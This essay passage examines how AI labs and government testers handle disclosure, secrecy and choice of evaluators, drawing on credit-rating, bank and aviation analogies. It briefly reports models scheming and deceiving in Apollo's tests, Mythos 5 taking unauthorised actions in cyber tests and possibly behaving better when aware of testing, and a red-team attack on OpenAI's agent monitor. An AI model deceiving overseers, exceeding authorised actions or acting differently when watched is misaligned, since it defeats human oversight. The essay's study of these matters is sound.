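Suppose now that 40% of labs have no result they can release, perhaps because nobody tested their model or because an agency classified the findings. Readers know the percentage but not which labs these are. The other 60% publish their score only if it is above some cut-off, x.

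Readers will judge a silent lab by the average of all the silent labs. Those with nothing to release average 50. Those hiding a result make up 0.6 × x/100 of all labs, and they average x/2. A lab with a score of exactly x must gain nothing either way, so the average for silent labs has to equal x:

(0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × x/100 × x/2) ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × x/100) = x

The solution is about 38.7, so labs with scores below about 39 stay silent. They make up 0.6 × 0.387, or about 23%, of all labs.

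In total, 63% of labs are silent. Most of these aren't hiding anything, but more than a third are, and readers can't tell which. Readers therefore treat the models of silent labs with nothing to hide as if they scored 39, when they would average 50 if the results were visible.

It takes surprisingly few innocent labs to shelter a lot of guilty ones:

| Labs with nothing they can release | Labs stay silent below a score of | Share of all labs hiding a result |
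|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 9 | 9% |
| 10% | 24 | 22% |
| 40% | 39 | 23% |
| 90% | 49 | 5% |

If only one lab in a hundred has a good reason not to disclose its results, nine others can give the same reason to withhold theirs. The last figure in the table falls only because so few labs have a result they want to hide.

Real readers are less careful than those in the example. Many won't notice that a system card has no section on government testing, so labs can probably hide more than the example suggests. A real evaluation also produces dozens of results, so a lab can publish 20 good ones and leave out the worst without appearing to withhold anything. But withholding a result is also riskier than in the example, because the result may leak or the tester may publish it.

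The model helps explain why secrecy rules matter even when officials adopt them for good reasons. If an agency classifies some results, forbids testers to publish others and won't confirm which models it has tested, a lab could have many innocent reasons for having no results to show. If readers at least knew that a test had taken place, the lab would find it harder to keep quiet about the results.

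### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI was to keep evaluating models inside government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the instruction. The pause came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

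Officials may also have been competing for control of the work. According to the same report, some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause has lasted for months. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. It reported that in August Congress had started asking why, and that the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre.

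At least one senator had asked earlier. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that published findings help later researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. But his main example was CAISI's work on Chinese models, which American labs would welcome seeing published.

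CAISI still publishes some of its work. Its joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out in July. On 24 November it asked for public comment on draft guidance about testing methods, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. But CAISI seems to have stopped publishing results for American labs' models.

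The pause also seems to restrict the tester more than the labs. Anthropic published its sentence about CAISI's favourable opinion on 30 June, three weeks after news of the pause. If CAISI had thought the safeguards were poor, Anthropic would have had little reason to say so, and CAISI would have been under instructions not to. The agreements may limit what a lab can quote, but they are unpublished too. As things stand, unfavourable results about American models may stay undisclosed even though favourable ones can be published.

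Even a lab's agreement to testing can be hard to track. In May 2026 the government page announcing CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared, and its link redirected to CAISI's general website. Nobody explained why at the time, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

### The framework nobody outside can read

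The voluntary framework that officials finished in August 2026 is supposed to set the rules for giving the government access to a model, including rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to make it public. Unless it is released, outsiders cannot know who may publish a result.

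The June order classifies the cyber tests but leaves open whether to publish the framework, so the administration seems to have chosen to keep all of it secret.

CBS News found that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale reported the group's concern that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption.

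The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, sending the group 132 pages by mid-September, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He says the framework has been only "very partly" revealed. The two sides also reached an agreement that month about further documents. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce the key ones, in a letter from the national cyber director's office. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

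The records released so far contain too little information to support or dispel the group's suspicion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework is honest or corrupt.

### The case for keeping results secret

Some secrecy is justified. A report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to do it, at least until the lab has fixed the problem. Test questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may learn the answers in training. If UK AISI had published the private cyber challenges it used on o1, it would have had to write new ones. Even announcing only that one model is far better at hacking than the rest carries some risk, because thieves would learn which one to steal. Budd concedes in his letter that foreign adversaries might try to take the technology.

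Secrecy may also make labs more candid. When METR wrote about the Hugging Face attack, its investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They say this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The admission is evidence that the candour argument is more than an excuse, because an evaluator with no money at stake took it seriously. It is also a rare first-hand account of how wanting future access can influence what the public reads. A government tester probably makes similar compromises, but CAISI isn't in a position to publish a footnote about them.

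None of this justifies the current level of secrecy in the United States. Attackers can use a working jailbreak or a list of dangerous questions, but they gain very little from knowing that CAISI tested a model for nine days, used a version without safeguards and ran out of time on biology. That information would help everyone else decide how much to trust a favourable result.

Disclosing a flaw also becomes less dangerous once it is fixed. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so it could safely describe them in public that September. Computer security researchers have for decades given makers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. A set delay would address most of the worry about attackers, but it wouldn't suit knowledge that stays dangerous, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious.

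### What METR and Apollo can publish

Private evaluators need the labs' permission too, and some of them have been more open about their terms than governments have.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and it asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

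Its position has improved since then, as its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 show:

| Work | What METR could see | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | No right to disclose findings outside the labs |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, early 2026 | The unredacted report and other materials | A review that also describes the redactions |
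| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Transcripts and messages from dates that OpenAI chose | A report from which OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR read the full version and told the public about the parts that Anthropic had removed (METR, 2026). Readers can't see the removed text, but METR, which is outside the company, has read it and can judge whether it matters.

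METR got a similar arrangement from OpenAI in August. They agreed at the start that METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and they tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the noted cuts.

OpenAI used its rights to limit the public version of METR's report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed some of its emphasis and tone after hearing from the company.

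The statement about redactions is a clever answer to the problem Dye described, because readers no longer have to guess whether a redaction was made for a legitimate reason. But it covers only what METR saw. If something embarrassing happened on 25 June, the day before the period in scope began, METR could still honestly sign it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. That is a fair standard to aim for, but METR doesn't have the board's legal powers. If it had held out for better terms, it would probably have risked having no investigation to publish.

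METR's finances give it some freedom to hold out against labs. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier lab employees, though UK AISI is among its funders. But it accepts free use of the labs' models, and it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation.

METR is very secretive about work in progress. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which lab's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Labs would be unlikely to share an unreleased model without this secrecy. But if a lab quietly ended such a test after a bad result, nobody outside the lab and the research team would know the test had taken place.

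Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether models deceive the people they work for, has published harsh findings, some of them in the labs' own documents. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 without access to the model's hidden reasoning, and the results appeared in both the company's system card and Apollo's own paper.

In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic added that this version had a serious known problem. For the final model, Anthropic relied on its own tests, which found much less deception.

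Anthropic could have left Apollo's advice on Opus 4 out of the system card, and to its credit, it didn't. But the inclusion of one harsh verdict doesn't show that Apollo had a right to publish it. Apollo's warning also concerned a version that customers never used, so readers had to take Anthropic's word about the final model. Readers can learn more about what an evaluator was allowed to see and say from METR's published terms, although Apollo's advice is the blunter finding.

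Labs will soon sign many more contracts of this kind. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on AI has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those contracts let the lab decide which results are disclosed, the public could learn little from the additional audits.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Formal terms cover only part of what an evaluator learns. METR's investigators depended on OpenAI employees who answered their questions and collected data for them. If those employees become afraid to talk, the evaluator will learn less, whatever the contract allows.

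On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared, or with whom.

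The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

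In the letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its rules, since its agreement with METR on what could be disclosed would mean little if any employee could share whatever seemed useful. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company punished an employee for how he handled a conversation it had assigned him, without explaining what he did wrong. His former colleagues would then have no way to know which conversations are safe, and the cautious ones would say less to the next evaluator.

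OpenAI did not cut METR off. On 22 October, 13 days after the company confirmed the dismissals, METR published the results of a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, had spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. Some or all of that work may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI will let METR publish than of how freely OpenAI's staff will talk to METR from now on.

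## Can labs choose the evaluator that suits them?

A lab has no need to hide a bad result if it can avoid getting one, or get a better one elsewhere. Evaluation-shopping of this kind is possible when

- more than one evaluator can test the model;
- their results sometimes differ;
- the lab chooses which of them to use;
- the lab can keep quiet about the results it dislikes.

The last condition matters only to a lab that collects several results and publishes the best, because a lab that goes straight to the most lenient evaluator has no other results to hide.

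### How much a lab can gain

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each evaluator is honest but has an independent 20% chance of missing it. A lab that hires one evaluator has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it hires three, it will have a clean report to publish as long as at least one of them misses the capability. The chance that all three find it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so the lab has a 49% chance of getting a clean report. With five evaluators, the chance is 67%.

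The lab gains only because the evaluators make different mistakes. If they all used the same method and missed the same things, hiring five would help the lab no more than hiring one. In practice they probably share some blind spots. The middle row of the table shows the case where half of each evaluator's misses come from a blind spot common to all three.

| Evaluators' errors | One evaluator misses the danger | At least one of three misses it | All three miss it |
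|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half of misses shared | 20% | 37% | 10% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The third column gives the lab's chance of looking safe if it can pick which report to publish, and the fourth gives its chance if it has to publish all three. If the evaluators' errors are independent, requiring the lab to publish all three cuts its chance of a completely clean record from 49% to under 1%.

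Readers can also correct for a lab's choice of evaluator if they know how many evaluators tested the model. Suppose one model in ten has the dangerous capability and evaluators never raise a false alarm. A clean report from a lab's only evaluator lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. If the lab picked that report from five, the chance falls only to about 7%. If three evaluators tested the model and all gave clean reports, the chance falls below 0.1%. A reader who sees one clean report and doesn't know how many others exist can't tell which of these figures applies.

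Shopping for evaluators this way also creates a risk for the lab that the example leaves out. A lab with two warnings and one clean report in its files knows that its model is probably dangerous, and an enforcement agency might one day read the warnings.

### Credit ratings

Companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay the money. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a mathematical model of a seller who sees several ratings before choosing which to publish. The agencies are all honest, and are as likely to rate too harshly as too kindly. Published ratings are still too high when the asset is complicated, because the agencies then disagree more and the seller has a wider range to choose from.

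If two agencies' scores typically miss the truth by 2 points (one standard deviation, with normally distributed errors), the higher of the two will be about 1 point too high on average. If they typically miss by 10 points, the higher score will be nearly 6 points too high, and the highest of three will be more than 8 points too high. More competition between agencies therefore makes the problem worse. This result assumes that buyers take the published rating at face value.

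AI models are more like complicated assets than simple ones, because different evaluators' tests can give different results for the same model. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, it scored higher than the best comparison model on one institute's cyber tests and lower on the other's.

Competition may also change how agencies behave. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, whose share of American corporate ratings rose from about a tenth in the late 1990s to about a third a decade later. In industries where Fitch had gained more business, the two older agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings than in industries where it had gained less. Those ratings also matched bond prices less closely and were worse at predicting defaults.

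This is better evidence that evaluators become more lenient than that clients hide results, because the older agencies rated nearly every large public corporate bond anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and disputed it, attributing the pattern to industry differences unrelated to Fitch's arrival.

### Banks with two supervisors

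Shopping for a lenient evaluator would be pointless if competent officials applying the same rules always reached the same verdict. American banking offers an unusually good test of whether they do. State and federal supervisors take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the ratings each supervisor gave the same bank. Because the law set the timetable, the banks could not arrange to see the more lenient inspector in a bad year.

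Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported worse loans and lower profits under federal supervisors, which suggests that these supervisors made them admit to problems. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid their government aid.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no evidence that officials went easy on banks in the hope of a job there. An AI tester could likewise be lenient because it has little money or a patriotic attachment to its country's labs, even if nobody wants a favour.

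Banks can't choose their inspector under the rotation, but they can change supervisors by changing the type of licence they hold. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that supervisors rated newly arrived banks more favourably than similar banks they already supervised. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched in this way in March 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

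CAISI and UK AISI don't live on fees from labs, but the fear of losing access may tempt them in a similar way.

### Twenty-seven versions on one ranking

A lab can also seek a favorable result from a single evaluator by submitting many versions of its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores.

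The site let some companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and then choose which ones to put on the public ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025. In a simulation, a company that tested ten versions could expect its best score to be about 100 points higher than if it had tested one.

They also ran a trial on the site itself, submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 17 points apart, enough for several other models to rank between them. A company that could choose the higher score would have moved up the ranking without improving its model.

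The ranking's operators disputed the study, arguing that a model keeps collecting new votes after its release, so the effect of a lucky start fades. The 27 versions also differed from one another, and testing different versions to find out which one people like is ordinary product development. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking.

But Meta gained in another way when it launched Llama 4. It advertised second place for an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. When the site ranked the version that people could download, it came 32nd. New votes can't correct this kind of mismatch, because the advertised score belongs to a different model from the one released.

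Labs want to look capable on a ranking like this, but in a safety test they may want to look harmless. The same method would work there if the evaluator let a lab submit several versions and report only the one that seemed least dangerous. Nobody has published a comparable count for safety tests.

### Britain has to wait

The events of September and October 2026 are the closest that governments and labs have come to an open dispute over who tests first.

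A warning had come in June, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models and White House officials signalled "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*).

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had not submitted the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out. Anthropic explained that the model was available only to US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It did not say publicly why the institute could not test the model in the meantime. IT Pro reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

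The restriction to American organisations does not fully explain why Britain's testers could not examine Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the more heavily guarded version, was for general use, even though Britain's testers had not been able to examine the less guarded one.

OpenAI behaved differently that week. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after UK AISI had tested it.

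On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that Politico relied on a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

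The senior official said Washington wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with allies. That is sensible if a model can break into computers, because government departments could use it to find and fix their own weak points first. It makes less sense for a model already on sale. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report, so British officials could have bought access to them, though not to versions with reduced safeguards.

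Press accounts differ on how far the request went. Kelly wrote that UK AISI would not get access to the new models, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Politico reported a request to wait. But waiting can have the same effect as a refusal if the lab releases the model as soon as the Americans finish, because the British testers then cannot influence the safeguards before launch.

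Koopman (2026) reports in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* that UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had backed down and American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Butcher lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI among the labs affected, although the September reports named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan was due to give a speech on 12 October arguing that labs can't be left to regulate themselves, so Britain doesn't seem to have agreed to keep quiet in exchange for the reversal.

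Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. Nobody has published when the White House made or withdrew its request, so the labs may have held models back for longer.

### Did the labs choose this?

The events between 24 September and 11 October look much more like a government allocating access than a lab shopping for an evaluator. A lab that was shopping would drop a harsh tester on its own initiative, keep a gentler one, and have no reason to come back. Under government allocation, several labs would change course together when officials asked, and could change back when officials relented. The White House made the request to two competitors, based it on their nationality, and later ended it.

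Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 is harder to classify. It came weeks after UK AISI's embarrassing report on Mythos 5, and more than three weeks before anyone reported a White House request. Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, which is possible only if officials made the request before 1 September or Anthropic expected it.

The senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", which gives some support for an early date. But UK AISI tested Astra before its release, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. Either American testers had finished with Astra in time for the British to test it, or the policy did not apply to every model. The public evidence doesn't show which.

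Anthropic also had its own reason to be cautious with Washington, because the commerce secretary had told it in June that he could bring back the export controls. It may have held Mythos 5.1 back without an explicit request. If so, it chose a tester to please a government rather than to get a better verdict.

The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives a little more evidence. It cites outside testing by METR, which supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of speeding up AI research on its own. UK AISI had criticised Mythos 5 for something else, the unauthorised actions it took in cyber tests, so METR's agreement did not replace the check that had gone badly. However, Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents in cyber tests. A company that wanted only a flattering account would probably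 not have done that.

A government that decides which evaluators get access to a model can harm the public as much as a lab that picks the evaluator it prefers. CAISI has paused its reports on American models, so UK AISI was the main government tester still publishing unwelcome findings about them. Withholding models from UK AISI meant fewer tests and removed the one whose results were most likely to reach the public. There is no evidence that the White House intended this.

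The White House was not neutral between the testers either. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office made the request, had already been invited to help manage CAISI.

### CAISI or the NSA

OpenAI has also expressed a preference among US evaluators. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA the leading role in classified cyber testing. A day later, SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI's policy paper differed from the White House on this point, as OpenAI wanted CAISI at the centre.

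In July OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced models and that this work should strengthen CAISI. He asked Congress to consider carefully how CAISI should work with the rest of government and what role it should have "at the center of testing". He did not mention the NSA. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to run evaluations before release, but its summary of the plan does not name a lead agency.

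The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary scheme.

A suspicious reader could think OpenAI prefers CAISI to the NSA because it expects an easier evaluation. CAISI is small, has no veto and belongs to a department that promotes American business. The NSA is a powerful intelligence agency with some of the world's best hackers, and it might find more problems.

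Labs could also have less suspicious reasons for preferring CAISI. It covers biology and chemistry as well as cyber, while the order's scheme covers only cyber. CAISI's staff have worked with OpenAI's engineers since 2024 and can discuss more of their findings with people who lack security clearances. A lab might also worry about giving a model with strong hacking skills to an agency that conducts hacking operations.

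To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to see both agencies' results on the same models. If CAISI regularly missed dangers that the NSA found, OpenAI's preference would look bad. Neither agency has published such results.

In its June blueprint, OpenAI also proposes that Congress make CAISI the lead tester by law and make testing compulsory. This would limit OpenAI's own later choices, because a lab could no longer switch to another agency whenever it expected a harsh report. The risk is that a lab might gain more by influencing the choice of a permanent tester once than by choosing a tester for each new model.

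The administration may be making the dispute less important. Besides the plan to move CAISI officials to the White House, Reuters reports that President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar in October. If intelligence and White House officials direct the testing regardless of which agency carries it out, OpenAI's tests may carry CAISI's name but lack the civilian control that OpenAI seemed to want.

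### Hiring a private evaluator

Labs have much more freedom with private evaluators, since labs usually decide whom to hire, for which subject and on what terms. OpenAI used Irregular for hacking, Gray Swan for prompt injection and SecureBio for biology, and Anthropic has relied on METR. Choosing different specialists for different subjects is good practice, and so is rehiring a firm that did well. But outsiders see only the firm's name, so they can't tell whether the lab chose it for its skill or because it was agreeable.

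Research on company audits shows how one might test whether labs can choose a favourable evaluator. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated what audit report each company in a British sample would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditor. The opposite decisions would have led to more bad reports, so the companies' actual decisions had helped them. Some researchers had earlier thought that switching didn't work, because companies that change auditor often still get a bad report from the new one. Lennox's comparison is a better test because it takes into account the report a company would have received by staying.

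Researchers can't repeat this study on AI labs yet. Lennox could use a published audit report for each company every year, and changes of auditor were public. AI labs choose what to disclose about their evaluators, and each lab has released only a few models that received serious outside testing.

There is no publicly documented case of a lab replacing an evaluator to get a better verdict on the same model. Some cases come close. After Apollo warned about an early version of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied on its own tests for the final version, but the model had changed by then. Meta chose among versions of its model, but the evaluator stayed the same. Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, but its motive is unknown.

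The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that labs don't shop around for lenient evaluators. A lab that asked three firms for an informal opinion and hired the most lenient would leave hardly any public trace. OpenAI's conduct is somewhat better evidence. It gave UK AISI early access to Astra weeks after the institute published its report on unauthorised actions by both companies' models. A lab determined to avoid tough testers would probably have found an excuse not to give access.

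Labs are likely to have more chances to choose an evaluator that suits them as they hire the outside safety auditors that the White House wants, because the industry is young and few firms have a track record. Auditors who know that a lab can go elsewhere will face some of the pressure that pollution auditors faced in Gujarat.

### Why have several evaluators at all?

If all labs had to use the same evaluator, they couldn't shop for one that suits them, but nobody would catch that evaluator's mistakes. In the worked example, one evaluator misses the danger 20% of the time, while the chance that three independent evaluators all miss it is less than 1%. Having several evaluators makes the public much safer if their findings reach someone who acts on them.

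Disagreements between evaluators can be informative too. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, and both saw newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have been more aware of being tested. If awareness is the reason, their good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Readers with only one evaluator's account might never have learned that the question was open.

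Having evaluators in different countries also helps protect their work from politics. The White House can tell CAISI to stop publishing, but it has no authority over UK AISI and could only ask American labs to stop giving it access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could act as an honest broker because it is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also warn that UK AISI faces more competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits, which gives labs that dislike it more alternatives.

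More evaluators help only if they make different mistakes, and AI evaluators have a lot in common. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. Common software saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could mislead all its users. Labs also hire some of the same firms. IT Pro traced the misconfigurations behind AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one contractor, Irregular. Five evaluators with the same software and contractor would be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, and five clean reports from them would provide little more assurance than one.

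## Which terms keep access without compromising the tester?

For 50 years, American aviation regulators have offered people protection in exchange for safety information. Their programmes show which terms can work for AI testing and how such an exchange goes wrong.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

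The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, tried to collect such reports itself in 1975. It promised not to use them against the senders, but pilots and others had misgivings about confessing to an agency that could punish them. So the FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to take over. Reynard, who directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, describes how it works in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*.

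A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a strip for the pilot's name. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, then deletes anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. Analysts pass urgent hazards to the FAA and put other reports in a public database.

The pilot gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement action, which lawyers call use immunity. And if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar, the pilot can show the stamped strip and avoid a fine or suspension. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions for this waiver:

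- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

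Reynard calls use immunity essential but thinks a reporting system could conceivably do without the waiver. The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a controversy, and he believes the broader version would eventually have brought down the programme. For AI, this supports limits on using test reports against a lab much more than it supports damages caps or safe harbours.

### What 50 years of reports achieved

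Aviation safety reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has issued over 8,150 safety alerts. Reynard found human error in more than 70% of reports, and most people who sent them readily admitted their own mistakes.

These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many lives it has saved. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. NASA also does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

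Reports also achieve nothing if officials don't act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport in just over three years. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, FlightGlobal reports. The FAA had not analysed such data sufficiently or acted in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). An investigator told the board that officials missed the pattern because they had largely reviewed the events one at a time, looking for broken rules (Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*).

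### When an airline reports itself

A separate FAA programme lets airlines report their own violations and avoid civil penalties. It is a closer match for AI testing because the agency deals repeatedly with a few large companies.

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told an FAA inspector that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The inspector should have made sure the aircraft were grounded. Instead he encouraged the airline to file a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty, and the aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days. Southwest later found cracks in five of them.

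The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA and Southwest. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures had been an FAA inspector assigned to the airline, and had moved from one job to the other in two weeks. FAA management also appeared to treat airlines, rather than passengers, as its main customers. The inspector general recommended a second reviewer for every disclosure, a cooling-off period of perhaps two years before a former inspector could represent an airline to the FAA, and regular rotation of supervisory inspectors, which the FAA rejected.

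It did add the second reviewer, but the reviewers often had little evidence to review. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014) found that 77 of 110 disclosures contained no details of any follow-up inspection. Three of the ten airlines examined had skipped the self-audits meant to confirm their repairs. An AI tester that reports a flaw and accepts the lab's word that it is fixed would make the same mistake.

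### Where the comparison with labs fails

With only five labs, a tester can't offer the anonymity that NASA can offer one pilot among hundreds of thousands, because a description of an unusually capable model would probably identify its maker.

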